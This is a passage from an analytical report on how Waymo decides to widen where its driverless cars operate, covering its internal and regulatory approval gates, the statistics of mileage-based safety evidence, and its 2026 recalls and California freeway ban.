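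The Safety Board therefore uses judgment to combine the criteria. Waymo does not formally rank them, and one failing indicator seldom determines the decision. Two careful boards could read the same twelve reports and reach different decisions, especially if a release did well on crashes but slightly missed its target for blocked traffic.

Outsiders have no good way to check that judgment. The paper contains no numerical targets, although Waymo has described in other publications how it sets some of them. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree on metrics first and minimum benchmarks later. That may be the right order for a common standard, but it doesn't explain why Waymo couldn't publish its current targets. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a release passed easily or barely, or whether Waymo lowered a target from one year to the next.

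Waymo also writes the criteria, sets the targets, gathers the evidence and makes the decision itself, and it earns more if it decides to go ahead. It has some protection against wishful thinking because the team that writes its safety case, a structured argument for why the whole process should produce safe releases, is separate from the people who run the tests, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. These people can catch errors that the test owners miss, but they also work for Waymo.

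### How other developers decide

Other companies also seem to combine measurements with judgment. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who develop or test automated driving, each at a different company, across six countries. The interviewees used requirements, scenario coverage, performance measures and comparisons with human driving to decide when they had tested enough, but none of these provided a universal threshold.

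One interviewee described releasing a system in phases with mileage targets, which resembles Waymo's gradual rollouts. Two relied partly on engineering experience when it was unclear whether they had tested enough. Two others said that time and resources affected how much they tested. That is a less comforting reason to stop testing, and Waymo doesn't discuss in its published account whether it faces the same pressure.

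Among the nine companies, Song and colleagues found no generally effective way to decide what counts as "safe enough". One interviewee used structured safety arguments, much as Waymo does, but still found the top-level judgment difficult. Another complained that developers rarely share comparable results, so a company can't easily check its own standard against others'.

The researchers interviewed only nine people and recruited seven of them through existing contacts. Five of the nine worked for vehicle manufacturers, whose products may differ a good deal from a robotaxi service. One employee's description can't establish how a company's senior managers make their final decision. The interviews are better evidence that the problem is common than that other companies have a procedure like Waymo's.

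### The two outside gates in California

A gate is a decision point that a company must pass before the next stage begins. Waymo's internal review is one gate, and California requires two more: the DMV's approval of the ODD and the California Public Utilities Commission's (CPUC) approval of the passenger safety plan.

The DMV first approved Waymo's deployment in September 2021 and has amended the permit several times since. During 2025, the DMV had to be satisfied that the cars were safe to operate on public roads. Under the regulations it adopted in April 2026, it must be satisfied that they don't pose an unreasonable risk of a crash or injury. This is close to Waymo's own standard and just as open to interpretation, because the regulations don't define "unreasonable risk", as Inside Global Tech points out in a legal analysis.

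The passenger safety plan covers problems that a human driver would otherwise handle. Waymo has to explain how riders will find the right car, get in and out safely, and reach someone if they need help. It must also plan for hostile people inside or outside the car, and make its safety measures work for passengers with disabilities. The commission's staff can approve an updated plan themselves if it stays within what the commissioners have already authorized.

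Waymo went through both gates twice for the amendments that the DMV approved in 2025.

| | March amendment | November amendment |
|---|---|---|
| DMV approval | March 17, 2025 | November 21, 2025 |
| What it added | More of the San Francisco Peninsula, including San José | More of Northern and Southern California, including Sacramento and San Diego, and the Ojai vehicle |
| New plan sent to the CPUC | March 26, 2025 | January 28, 2026 |
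| First round of public comment | 23 responses in favor, no protests | 29 responses in favor, 2 protests |
| CPUC approval | May 19, 2025 | August 14, 2026 |
| Length of CPUC review | 54 days | 198 days |

In the first review, the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0003* (2025), staff found the plan complete and reasonable for a larger and more diverse domain. They looked at Waymo's support teams, including how the teams help a car through a difficult scene and how emergency crews can move it.

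Staff examined the second plan for longer. On May 1, 2026, they asked Waymo for more information about children riding alone and about rider safety when something disrupts the whole service. Neither request was about how well the car drives. Waymo replied two weeks later with details of its age checks, its methods for detecting minors in the car and its incident response teams. Huneycutt approved the plan in August.

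The two amendments also show that an outside approval can have little effect on when a service starts. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) explains that the November amendment changed only the geography in the ODD description, and that the description now also applied to the Ojai. The March description already included freeways, about eight months before customers could ride on them. For most of that time, the only remaining steps were freeway testing and then Waymo's own review.

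Waymo's filings refer to that internal gate. Its *Advice Letter 0003* (2025) described the company's technology as "highly transferable to new environments" and promised thorough validation before driverless operation in any new area. After the August 2026 approval, Waymo again said that its own safety framework would guide the pace of expansion, according to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*. Waymo decided when to expand within the limits the regulators set.

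California now requires more evidence. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a maker of ordinary cars that wants to enlarge its ODD must drive at least 25,000 test miles throughout the intended domain, submit an updated safety case, and certify that its cars can't drive themselves outside the domain. Neither 2025 amendment had to meet these rules, which came later.

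The mileage requirement is modest for a large company. A hundred cars each driving 100 miles a day would meet it in two and a half days. The safety case could be a much stronger check, because the DMV can ask for more information and have outside experts examine the argument, though the rules don't require outside review.

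## How far does safety evidence from one domain carry to the next?

Safety evidence carries over fairly well when the new domain has much the same hazards as the old one, but poorly when the expansion adds a hazard that the cars have seldom met. Severe crashes are so rare that it is often impossible to tell from crash counts which case applies.

### How many miles are enough?

If a certain kind of crash happens independently and at a constant average rate of r per mile (a Poisson process), the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so a company whose cars have driven n miles without such a crash can put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the rate.

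For an outcome that happens once per 100 million miles, the company would need 300 million miles without a single case to show that its cars do no worse. With one case, it would need about 474 million. Even with no crashes, the 25,000 test miles that California now requires for an expansion can rule out only crash rates above one per 8,300 miles. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers in the areas it serves have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles.

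In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they match the 2013 American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. They would need 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The required mileage rises quickly for more precise estimates and is lower for more common events.

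| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Its rate is no higher, given no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Its rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Its rate is lower, when it is really 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

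Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before a public release, and that developers would also need simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies. The 100-car fleet they assumed is out of date. By early 2026, Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week, which covers 300 million miles in about 75 weeks. A company also needs fewer miles if its cars are much better than human drivers rather than 20% better.

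The argument is harder to rebut for an ODD expansion, because n counts only the miles driven in the new condition. If a company's cars have driven 3 million freeway miles without a death, the upper bound is one death per million miles, about 90 times the national average for all roads. The company may have good reasons to believe the true rate is far lower, but those reasons have to come from evidence other than its freeway death count.

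The bound also depends on the events being independent. If a storm floods a district while 100 cars are driving there, their trips are closer to one test than to 100.

### What Waymo's record covers

Waymo's latest results cover 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

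| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo publishes the reductions and shows its own intervals as bars on a chart. The crash counts in the table are calculated from its published figures. The table's intervals are calculated by treating Waymo's crashes as a Poisson count and the human benchmark as exact.

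The benchmark comes from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same counties. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the figure for injuries because people report only about two-thirds of injury crashes to the police. These adjustments are sensible but incomplete. For example, Waymo can't match the time of day because it lacks the necessary data on human mileage.

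This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than average drivers on the streets where they have driven. The serious-injury result depends on only three crashes, but even the low end of its interval is a large reduction. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a difference.

#### Differences between cities

Waymo's record covers five areas: Phoenix (92 million miles), the San Francisco Bay Area (82 million), Los Angeles (67 million), Austin (21 million) and Atlanta (9 million). Its rate of injury crashes ranged from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human benchmark varied far more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

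These figures are encouraging for expansion to similar cities. A prediction of 0.7 injury crashes per million miles would have been roughly right for each area. The percentage reduction would have been harder to predict, since it ranged from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, mostly because human drivers' crash rates differ so much. But Waymo chose these cities and prepared for months in each, so they are not a random sample of places where it might drive.

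An independent comparison found larger differences. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

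San Francisco has Waymo's largest reduction in injury crashes by the company's own figures, but a fairly modest reduction in police-reportable crashes by IIHS's. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and outcomes. But they suggest that a city can look easy or hard to expand into depending on which crashes one counts.

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because companies must report crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. For other companies, outsiders can't tell whether a higher crash count reflects worse driving or more miles driven.

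#### What a new condition could change

Waymo's results exclude freeways because it had driven too few miles on them for a useful comparison. They also include no driving in appreciable snow or in the ten cities outside the five areas.

The 82% reduction in injury crashes is a poor starting point for forecasting safety on freeways. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against a benchmark of 404. That difference accounts for nearly half of the injury crashes it avoided, and freeways have no ordinary intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS), notes that an earlier comparison over 56.7 million miles also found Waymo's largest reduction at intersections.

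Waymo did less well in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 injury crashes against a benchmark of 169, a reduction of 48%. Freeways present many opportunities for this kind of collision, at higher speeds. Waymo's advantage on freeways could still be large, but the city average is little help in predicting its size.

An average can also hide a rare hazard. If one mile in 100,000 had standing water on the road, Waymo's total would include about 2,700 such miles. Suppose the cars had one injury crash per 1,000 of those miles, about 1,500 times their average rate. The hazard would still account for only three of the 183 injury crashes, and the overall reduction would look excellent.

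### Borrowing evidence from other cities

Insurers face the same problem when a robotaxi company enters a new city, because they have to set a price before the cars have much of a record there. The average rate from other cities may not fit the new one, and a small number of local crashes is an unreliable guide. Actuaries have long combined the two using credibility theory, which gives some weight to local experience and the rest to the wider average.

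*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applied this method to Waymo. The preprint covers San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, using 648 crashes from federal reports between June 2025 and April 2026 and an estimated 116 million miles.

Jang's full model estimates an adjustment for each city, each software version and each combination of the two, along with effects for conditions such as intersections, rain and night driving. It keeps each adjustment close to zero unless the data support a larger one. Statisticians call this partial pooling, because evidence from each city informs the estimates for the others, though their crash rates can still differ. Good results in Phoenix can somewhat lower a version's estimated crash rate in San Francisco.

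#### How much weight should a city's own crashes get?

In a simplified version with no software effects or other conditions, the weight on a city's own record is approximately:

Z = Nτ² / (Nτ² + 1)

N is the city's crash count, and τ is the spread in crash rates between cities on a logarithmic scale. If τ is 0.3, about two-thirds of cities have rates between 26% below and 35% above a typical city's rate.

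With 10 crashes, Nτ² is 0.9, so Z is 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47. With 100 crashes, Nτ² is 9 and Z is 0.90. Suppose a city has 8 crashes per million miles and the average elsewhere is 5. Its estimated rate would be about 6.2 after 10 crashes and 7.6 after 100, because a high rate based on 100 crashes is much less likely to be a fluke.

The weight given to the local record also depends on τ, the variation between cities. The more cities differ, the less reliable the wider average is as a guide to any one of them, and the sooner the local record matters more. If cities barely differ, even a hundred local crashes add little to the wider average.

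By this formula, all four of Jang's cities have enough crashes to rely mostly on their own records, but the weights in the paper's results are much lower, from 0.12 to 0.46.

| City | Crashes | Estimated miles | Crashes per million miles | Z from the formula, τ = 0.3 | Z in Jang's results | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 million | 6.98 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
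| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 million | 2.90 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 million | 7.23 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 million | 10.15 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

The difference comes from how each method treats variation within a city. The formula assumes that a city has a constant rate and that the count varies only by chance. Jang calculated the reported weights with an older actuarial method, Bühlmann–Straub, and estimated the variation within each city from its results across quarters and software versions. The rates evidently varied much more than chance alone would explain, which makes any city's average less reliable.

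The Bühlmann–Straub weights also depend on miles rather than crashes. Phoenix therefore gets more weight than San Francisco, even though it had about half as many crashes. The reported weights imply that a city needs about 56 million miles before its own record counts for half of the estimate.

Some of the variation within cities may be real, since Waymo changes its software and the neighborhoods it serves, but some may come from errors in the mileage estimates. Federal reports don't include miles, so Jang interpolated between Waymo's published totals and divided the result according to each city's share of all miles through December 2025.

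This division probably assigns too few miles to the cities that were growing fastest. Waymo's later totals imply that its cars drove about 10 million miles in Austin and 29 million in Los Angeles in the first half of 2026, while Jang's estimates for the whole 11-month period are 7.3 million and 25.7 million. The two highest crash rates in the table are therefore probably too high, although it isn't clear whether more accurate mileage estimates would raise or lower the weights.

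#### Can similarity between cities help?

Jang tested the approach by leaving out one city at a time and predicting its crashes from the other three. Models that allowed cities to differ did far better than one that assumed a single rate for all. A single rate fits Phoenix poorly. The other three cities had a combined rate of 7.4 crashes per million miles, which would mean about 345 crashes over Phoenix's estimated mileage, but the federal reports contain 134.

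This test compared partial pooling with complete pooling, which assumes every city has the same rate, and partial pooling did better. The preprint's abstract mislabels the alternative as "no pooling". The result therefore supports letting the rate vary by city, but it doesn't measure how much cities gain from sharing evidence.

Jang also tried to improve the predictions for each city by giving the most weight to data from similar cities. To measure similarity, Jang divided seven cities into 5,239 hexagons, each about 460 meters across, and described each hexagon by its roads, population, land use and past crashes. Jang then trained a small neural network to give similar representations to hexagons where human drivers crashed at similar rates. When Jang averaged these representations across each city and compared the averages, Phoenix and Austin had a similarity of 0.91 out of 1, and San Francisco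 and Boston had 0.87.

It is reasonable to give more weight to evidence from similar cities, since data from Phoenix should be more useful for predicting safety in Austin than in Boston. With only four cities to test it on, a learned measure of similarity did no better than treating all the cities as equally related. Jang then ran simulations in which similar cities did have similar crash rates. The learned measure needed about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of beating a simpler comparison of the cities' features.

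If the idea is right, detecting the advantage would take twelve cities. The simulations assumed the idea was right, so their result isn't evidence for it. A company also can't easily substitute more driving in its old cities for driving in new ones. Another 50 million miles in Phoenix would give a precise estimate of Phoenix's rate, but little information about how much cities differ from one another.

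Evidence is even scarcer for new kinds of conditions than for new cities. Waymo may eventually have good records from a dozen cities, but it has added freeways only once and has yet to open a service in snow. No one has a dozen comparable expansions from which to learn how well a safety record on city streets predicts safety under new conditions.

Jang's forecast for Denver illustrates how a similarity measure can mislead when it leaves out relevant conditions. Denver's closest matches among the four cities were Austin, at 0.76, and Phoenix, at 0.74. The similarity measure includes roads and people but no weather, and the wider model covers rain and fog but not snow. Denver can therefore score as similar to Phoenix even though winter driving in the two cities is very different.

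The forecast was 0.98 crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 3.94. For Miami, the interval was 0.05 to 11.35, a range of about 250 to 1. The central forecasts also look too low, since every city in the data had a rate of at least 2.9. The forecasting formula in the preprint's appendix leaves out the effect of the software version. Including it would multiply the rates by about six for the version in general use.

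The intervals are a sensible guide to how much local evidence should change a forecast. After three crashes in a hypothetical first million miles, the Miami forecast roughly triples, from 0.68 to 2.13. The Denver forecast less than doubles, from 0.98 to 1.76, because it was less uncertain to begin with.

The preprint has a single author, and its results need checking against actual mileage for each city and quarter. The crashes it counts are also a poor substitute for the liability claims that insurers pay, because companies must report crashes that other drivers caused and many of the collisions are very minor. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph.

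Jang puts the rate of reported crashes at more than ten times the rate of liability claims in an earlier study, which covered Waymo's first 25.3 million miles and included only 11 claims. Using minor crashes gives a model more data, but a city with many minor crashes doesn't necessarily have many serious injuries.

### New software and old miles

A human driver changes slowly, so last year's record is a fair guide to this year's driving, but a software release can change overnight how every car in the fleet brakes or turns. Miles driven on the old version are still useful evidence if the change was small, though the software that drove them is not quite the same. AI developers face the same problem when they update a model they have already tested.

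Waymo's published results combine all its releases. Waymo explains that splitting the miles by release would leave too few in each group for a useful comparison, and that most of the miles are recent. Combining them is reasonable for judging Waymo's effect on road safety so far, but less helpful for judging the current release, which may have driven only a small part of the 271 million miles.

Suppose a release stays in service for six weeks and vehicles running it drive 24 million miles. If nobody dies, the 3/n bound is one death per 8 million miles, or about 11 times the national average. The company can use its older record to argue for a much lower rate, but only by assuming that the new software didn't make fatal crashes more likely.

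Waymo's results suggest that its updates have not made injury crashes much more common overall. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after about 170 million miles, and the figure was the same after 220 million (Waymo, 2026) and 271 million. The most recent 100 million miles must therefore also have had about 82% fewer injury crashes, even though the software, fleet and service areas had all changed.

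The injury rate is good evidence about common crashes but weak evidence about rare situations. For example, an engineer might make self-driving cars less hesitant around parked trucks and so avoid many small delays and rear-end collisions. The same change could leave the cars less time to stop for a child who runs out from behind a truck. Nobody would see this added danger in the injury rate until enough of these cases had occurred.

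Public data are too coarse to compare the releases. The 648 crashes in Jang's data have only three software labels, and one of them covers about 99% of the crashes. The model's estimated crash rate for this version is about 14 times that of another, which probably reflects how the miles were split between labels more than any real difference. Waymo could do this analysis much better with its own records of which car ran which release on which day.

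Even with complete records, Waymo would be slow to detect a change in the rate of severe crashes. At 4 million miles a week, its cars have about three injury crashes a week. If a release doubled that rate, the company would probably notice within a month or two. Serious-injury crashes happen about 1.1 times per 100 million miles, so a release that doubled their rate would cause roughly one extra crash in six months. Waymo would probably have replaced the software before it could tell whether the release or chance explained the extra crash. For these crashes, it therefore has to rely mainly on the collision risk it predicts and the emergencies it stages before each release.

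## What happened when approved conditions proved unsafe?

In 2026, Waymo withdrew from freeways and flood-prone roads, two sets of conditions it had approved. Its early corrections didn't work in either case, and its cars drove into more closed lanes and more floods. California's DMV then barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways.

Waymo made several of these corrections through safety recalls. An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and describe a remedy. For most cars, the remedy requires a visit to a garage. Waymo owns its fleet, so it can change the cars' software, maps or permitted conditions without notifying owners.

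### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going.

The software detected the flooding but responded wrongly by slowing the car, which is sensible for a puddle but dangerous for a flood. Waymo found the defect only on higher-speed roads, where stopping in the lane is also risky because drivers behind may not expect it. That may be why the software didn't stop the car, but Waymo left the space for a cause blank.

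The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep its cars off higher-speed roads at times and places with an elevated risk of flooding. The recall report calls this a change to the "approved scope of operation", which amounts to an ODD restriction. Four days later, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall of 3,791 vehicles.

The restriction was an interim remedy. Waymo told Transport Topics that it was working on additional software safeguards, and in May NHTSA reminded the company that it still had to describe the final remedy. In the meantime, Waymo had to predict which roads might flood.

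Waymo's predictions, or the limits it based on them, weren't good enough. About a month after the restriction, Waymo stopped its service in Atlanta and three Texas cities because robotaxis had been entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. If some of those streets had low speed limits, the interim remedy didn't cover them.

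Any restriction of this kind involves a trade-off between safety and service. Suppose Waymo closes a road to its cars when the forecast chance of flooding is above 5%, and a storm gives 50 roads a 4% chance each. All 50 stay open, and on average two of them flood. A lower threshold would close more of the roads that flood, but also many that stay dry. Suspending service across the city would remove the hazard completely, but it would also cancel every trip that would have been safe.

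### Closed freeway lanes in the spring

On the same day as the San Antonio flood, Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing a separate problem in Phoenix, where cars had driven past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones, once on April 11 and five times on April 19. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that the committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how the cars recognized and responded to closures.

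On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Elliot Slade, who was riding in a Waymo with his fiancée that month, told CBS News that their car sped up despite construction signs, lights and police in the distance. The police chased the car, which eventually left the highway for a residential neighborhood.

The Phoenix cars had missed closures marked at a ramp. The Bay Area cars were already on the freeway and crossed into the closed lanes from an open one. Waymo said that in the Bay Area incidents the software either failed to recognize the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. For example, a car might avoid a vehicle braking ahead by moving into a lane that is empty because it is closed, which would take the car toward the workers.

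Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19. The Safety Board discussed the problem on June 1, asked for more information, and decided a week later to recall 3,871 vehicles, all the cars then capable of driverless freeway driving.

Waymo began installing new software on June 16. The update was meant to help the car recognize construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards, and slow down if it might already be in one. Waymo also improved how it identified planned construction zones and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

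Waymo reported to NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on June 25, four days before the last cars received the update. News reports put the return in July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) dates it to July 29 in Phoenix. The June date may refer to driving without public passengers, though the recall report doesn't specify.

Waymo justified resuming by citing changes to its software and procedures. The company may well have tested these changes thoroughly, but the recall report gives no test results, such as how many closures the updated cars handled correctly, so readers can't judge from it how strong the case for resuming was.

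### The November restriction

The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6. On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

A day later, the California Highway Patrol was using patrol cars to hold back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco while debris was cleared from the road. A driverless Waymo tried to get past, driving briefly onto the shoulder. According to Freedom Bunker, several officers had to block it with their cruisers before it stayed back with the other traffic.

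Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* reports that Waymo narrowed its scope of operation that same day, November 6, to reduce the risk of entering closed lanes. Three more incidents occurred on November 9. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* adds that Waymo imposed further limits on November 10 and 11, and that by then all 4,488 cars in the resulting recall had an interim remedy.

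The DMV imposed its own restriction on November 11. It covers passenger service and driverless testing on every California freeway, and the public learned of it on November 17. It is unclear from the dates whether Waymo had decided to leave the freeways before it received the order.

The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* quotes DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman as saying that the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones where workers, vehicles and equipment were present. The department also pointed out that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrections for similar incidents in May, so it was objecting to the failed corrections as well as the driving.

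Waymo extended the pause to its freeway markets outside California. It filed a new recall over the closed lanes on November 19. When Rivers reported on the recall on November 30, Waymo still had no final remedy and its cars remained off the freeways.

### Why the corrections didn't hold

Waymo has had similar trouble with school buses. It updated its software in late 2025 after its cars passed stopped buses with flashing red lights. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether that update had failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

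| Problem | Waymo's correction | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded higher-speed roads | Excluded roads at times of elevated flood risk, April 20 | Cars entered flooded streets in Georgia and Texas in May |
| Planned freeway closures in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving and improved the response to closures, from April | Seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on May 18 |
| Closed freeway lanes | Updated the software, June 16 to 29 | Eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 |
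| Closed freeway lanes | Narrowed the scope of operation, November 6 | Three incidents on November 9 |
| Stopped school buses | Updated the software, late 2025 | Most of the reported violations |

On freeways, each fix seems to have suited the previous failure better than the next one. After Phoenix, Waymo worked on planned closures, and the Bay Area cars then drove between cones. The June update improved how a car responded to emergency vehicles when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. On Interstate 280, the patrol cars were holding back traffic because of debris, so the improvement might not have applied.

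The word "freeway" in an ODD covers many different situations. Suppose signs, cones, work trucks or patrol cars can mark a closure, and a car can approach it from a ramp, from the next lane or from behind slowing traffic. With day and night, that makes 24 variants, not counting what other drivers do, such as braking suddenly beside the cones. A company can test construction zones many times and still have little evidence about most of these variants.

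Waymo had identified the general problem before it opened freeways to the public. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at Waymo, said at the time that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. Tekedra Mawakana, the company's co-chief executive, also said that the unusual cases there were different. Since Waymo knew about the hazard, it probably either tested for it too little or didn't adequately fix the problems its tests found.

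Another possibility is that newer software handled closures worse than older software. Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, suggested something like this to The Verge, according to Clubic's summary of his comments. He thinks subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, have caused Waymo trouble since it moved to "end-to-end" AI, which learns from examples instead of following rules engineers write. Such a system can go wrong when something familiar appears in an unusual setting.

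If Koopman is right, some of the evidence from Waymo's long period of employee-only freeway rides was out of date by the time the public was riding. But he is an outside expert without Waymo's data, and the recall report does not mention such a change or attribute the problem to a particular software release.

Higher speeds made the mistakes harder to recover from. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so a car at 65 mph needs nearly seven times the distance it needs at 25 mph. Remote help is also less useful, because the car travels farther while it waits for a reply. If a worker takes ten seconds to understand a scene and respond, the car travels about 370 feet at 25 mph and about 950 feet at 65 mph. At the higher speed, it may be well into the construction zone by then.

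### When removing a condition helps

Restricting the ODD is a fast safety measure. Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the San Antonio flood and on the day after the Bay Area incidents, while the software update for construction zones took another four weeks. Engineers can also restrict the ODD before they fully understand a fault, as long as they know which conditions to avoid.

Removing an unsafe condition from the approved domain works well when the company can predict where the hazard will be. Road agencies schedule some construction, so Waymo can keep its cars away from those sites, and forecasts give some warning of floods. Traffic breaks for debris are unscheduled, so the only sure way to keep driverless cars out of them on freeways is to stop the cars from using freeways at all.

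Some hazards are even harder to exclude. In May 2026, a Waymo stopped correctly at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic by hand, but passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. When the way ahead looked clear, the car drove on without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction, according to Tiền Phong. The software did not keep applying the officer's instruction while the officer was out of sight.

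An officer may direct traffic at almost any intersection, so Waymo couldn't remove this condition without closing most of its service. Instead, it changed the software and finished the update on November 6, about six months after the collision. It filed the recall for this fault on the same day as the recall for closed lanes. Waymo identified only one collision from the fault, which makes its decision to keep driving easier to defend. However, the cars were exposed to the hazard until they received the update.

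The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes another kind of restriction, temporary zones that driverless cars may not enter during a public safety incident and must leave if already inside. These zones could work for a large fire or a long police operation. They would be less useful for a traffic break that lasts a few minutes, particularly since the Highway Patrol had no communication with Waymo about the Interstate 280 incident.

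Waymo kept most of its business under the freeway restriction, continuing to serve more than half a million trips a week on other roads. Engadget noted that avoiding freeways could change the length and cost of trips, which is a loss for riders. The trade is good for safety because it moves trips from roads where Waymo has little published safety evidence to roads where its record is strong.

### Does Waymo's safety record answer the DMV?

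Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. It later said the same of the other closed-lane events in its November recall. The company also told Potter that the episodes were "largely isolated incidents", and it has long pointed to its low overall crash rates compared with human drivers.

The claim that the incidents were rare is fair. Waymo recorded 11 in 40 days, while its cars probably made close to three million trips, or about one per 260,000 trips. The rate per freeway trip must be higher, because many trips don't use freeways, but most freeway trips would still have been uneventful. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, based on federal data.

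This doesn't answer the DMV's point, though. The department was concerned about one condition, and Waymo's published crash reductions exclude freeways. The company could have an excellent record in cities and still have a serious problem with closed freeway lanes.

The absence of collisions is also weak evidence that the risk was low. If each of the 11 incidents had carried an independent 24% chance of a collision, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none. The real risk may be far lower, but 11 incidents are too few to establish that. On Interstate 280, the car also hit no one, but the police had to intervene to hold it back.

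Waymo could have made a better argument by comparing its cars with human drivers, who also enter closed lanes. The DMV's public statement doesn't show that Waymo's cars do so more often, and if people were much worse, the restriction might move some riders into more dangerous cars. But thousands of Waymos can share the same fault, while a careless driver's mistake usually affects one car. When the fault has returned after several corrections, a regulator has good reason to ask for proof that the next correction works before lifting the restriction.

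### What would justify a return?

The DMV's restriction has no end date. According to CBS News, Waymo must provide evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, and the department will then review the corrections. This condition is stricter than the one Waymo appears to have met in June, based on its recall reports, because finishing a software update wouldn't be enough. The DMV hasn't said publicly how many successful encounters it wants, or of what kinds.

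Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, but road testing alone would be slow. If the test cars meet closed lanes a tenth as often as the full fleet did in October and early November, they would have about one incident every 36 days at the old failure rate. Waymo would then need roughly 109 days without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all, and longer if incidents cluster, as these did. Track tests and simulation would be quicker if they include the kinds of closure that Waymo's earlier tests missed.

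## Can a general-purpose AI system be given an operational design domain?

A company can write a useful ODD for an AI product that does a few jobs with a few tools. The developer of a general assistant can write only part of one, and writing one for a general-purpose model is impractical. The main obstacle is that the user chooses the task.

Commentators have held Waymo up as an example for AI companies. An opinion column in Advisor Perspectives (2024) called Waymo's lead over less careful rivals a lesson for companies rushing ahead with AI. LawNext's *What Legal Innovators Can Learn about Agentic AI from Waymo* applies the comparison to agents in legal work and recommends guardrails and points where a person takes over. Both pieces offer general lessons about caution, while safety engineers have made more detailed proposals. Those proposals mostly cover how to describe and enforce a domain,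 rather than how to widen one in steps as Waymo did.

### Why safety engineers want a written domain

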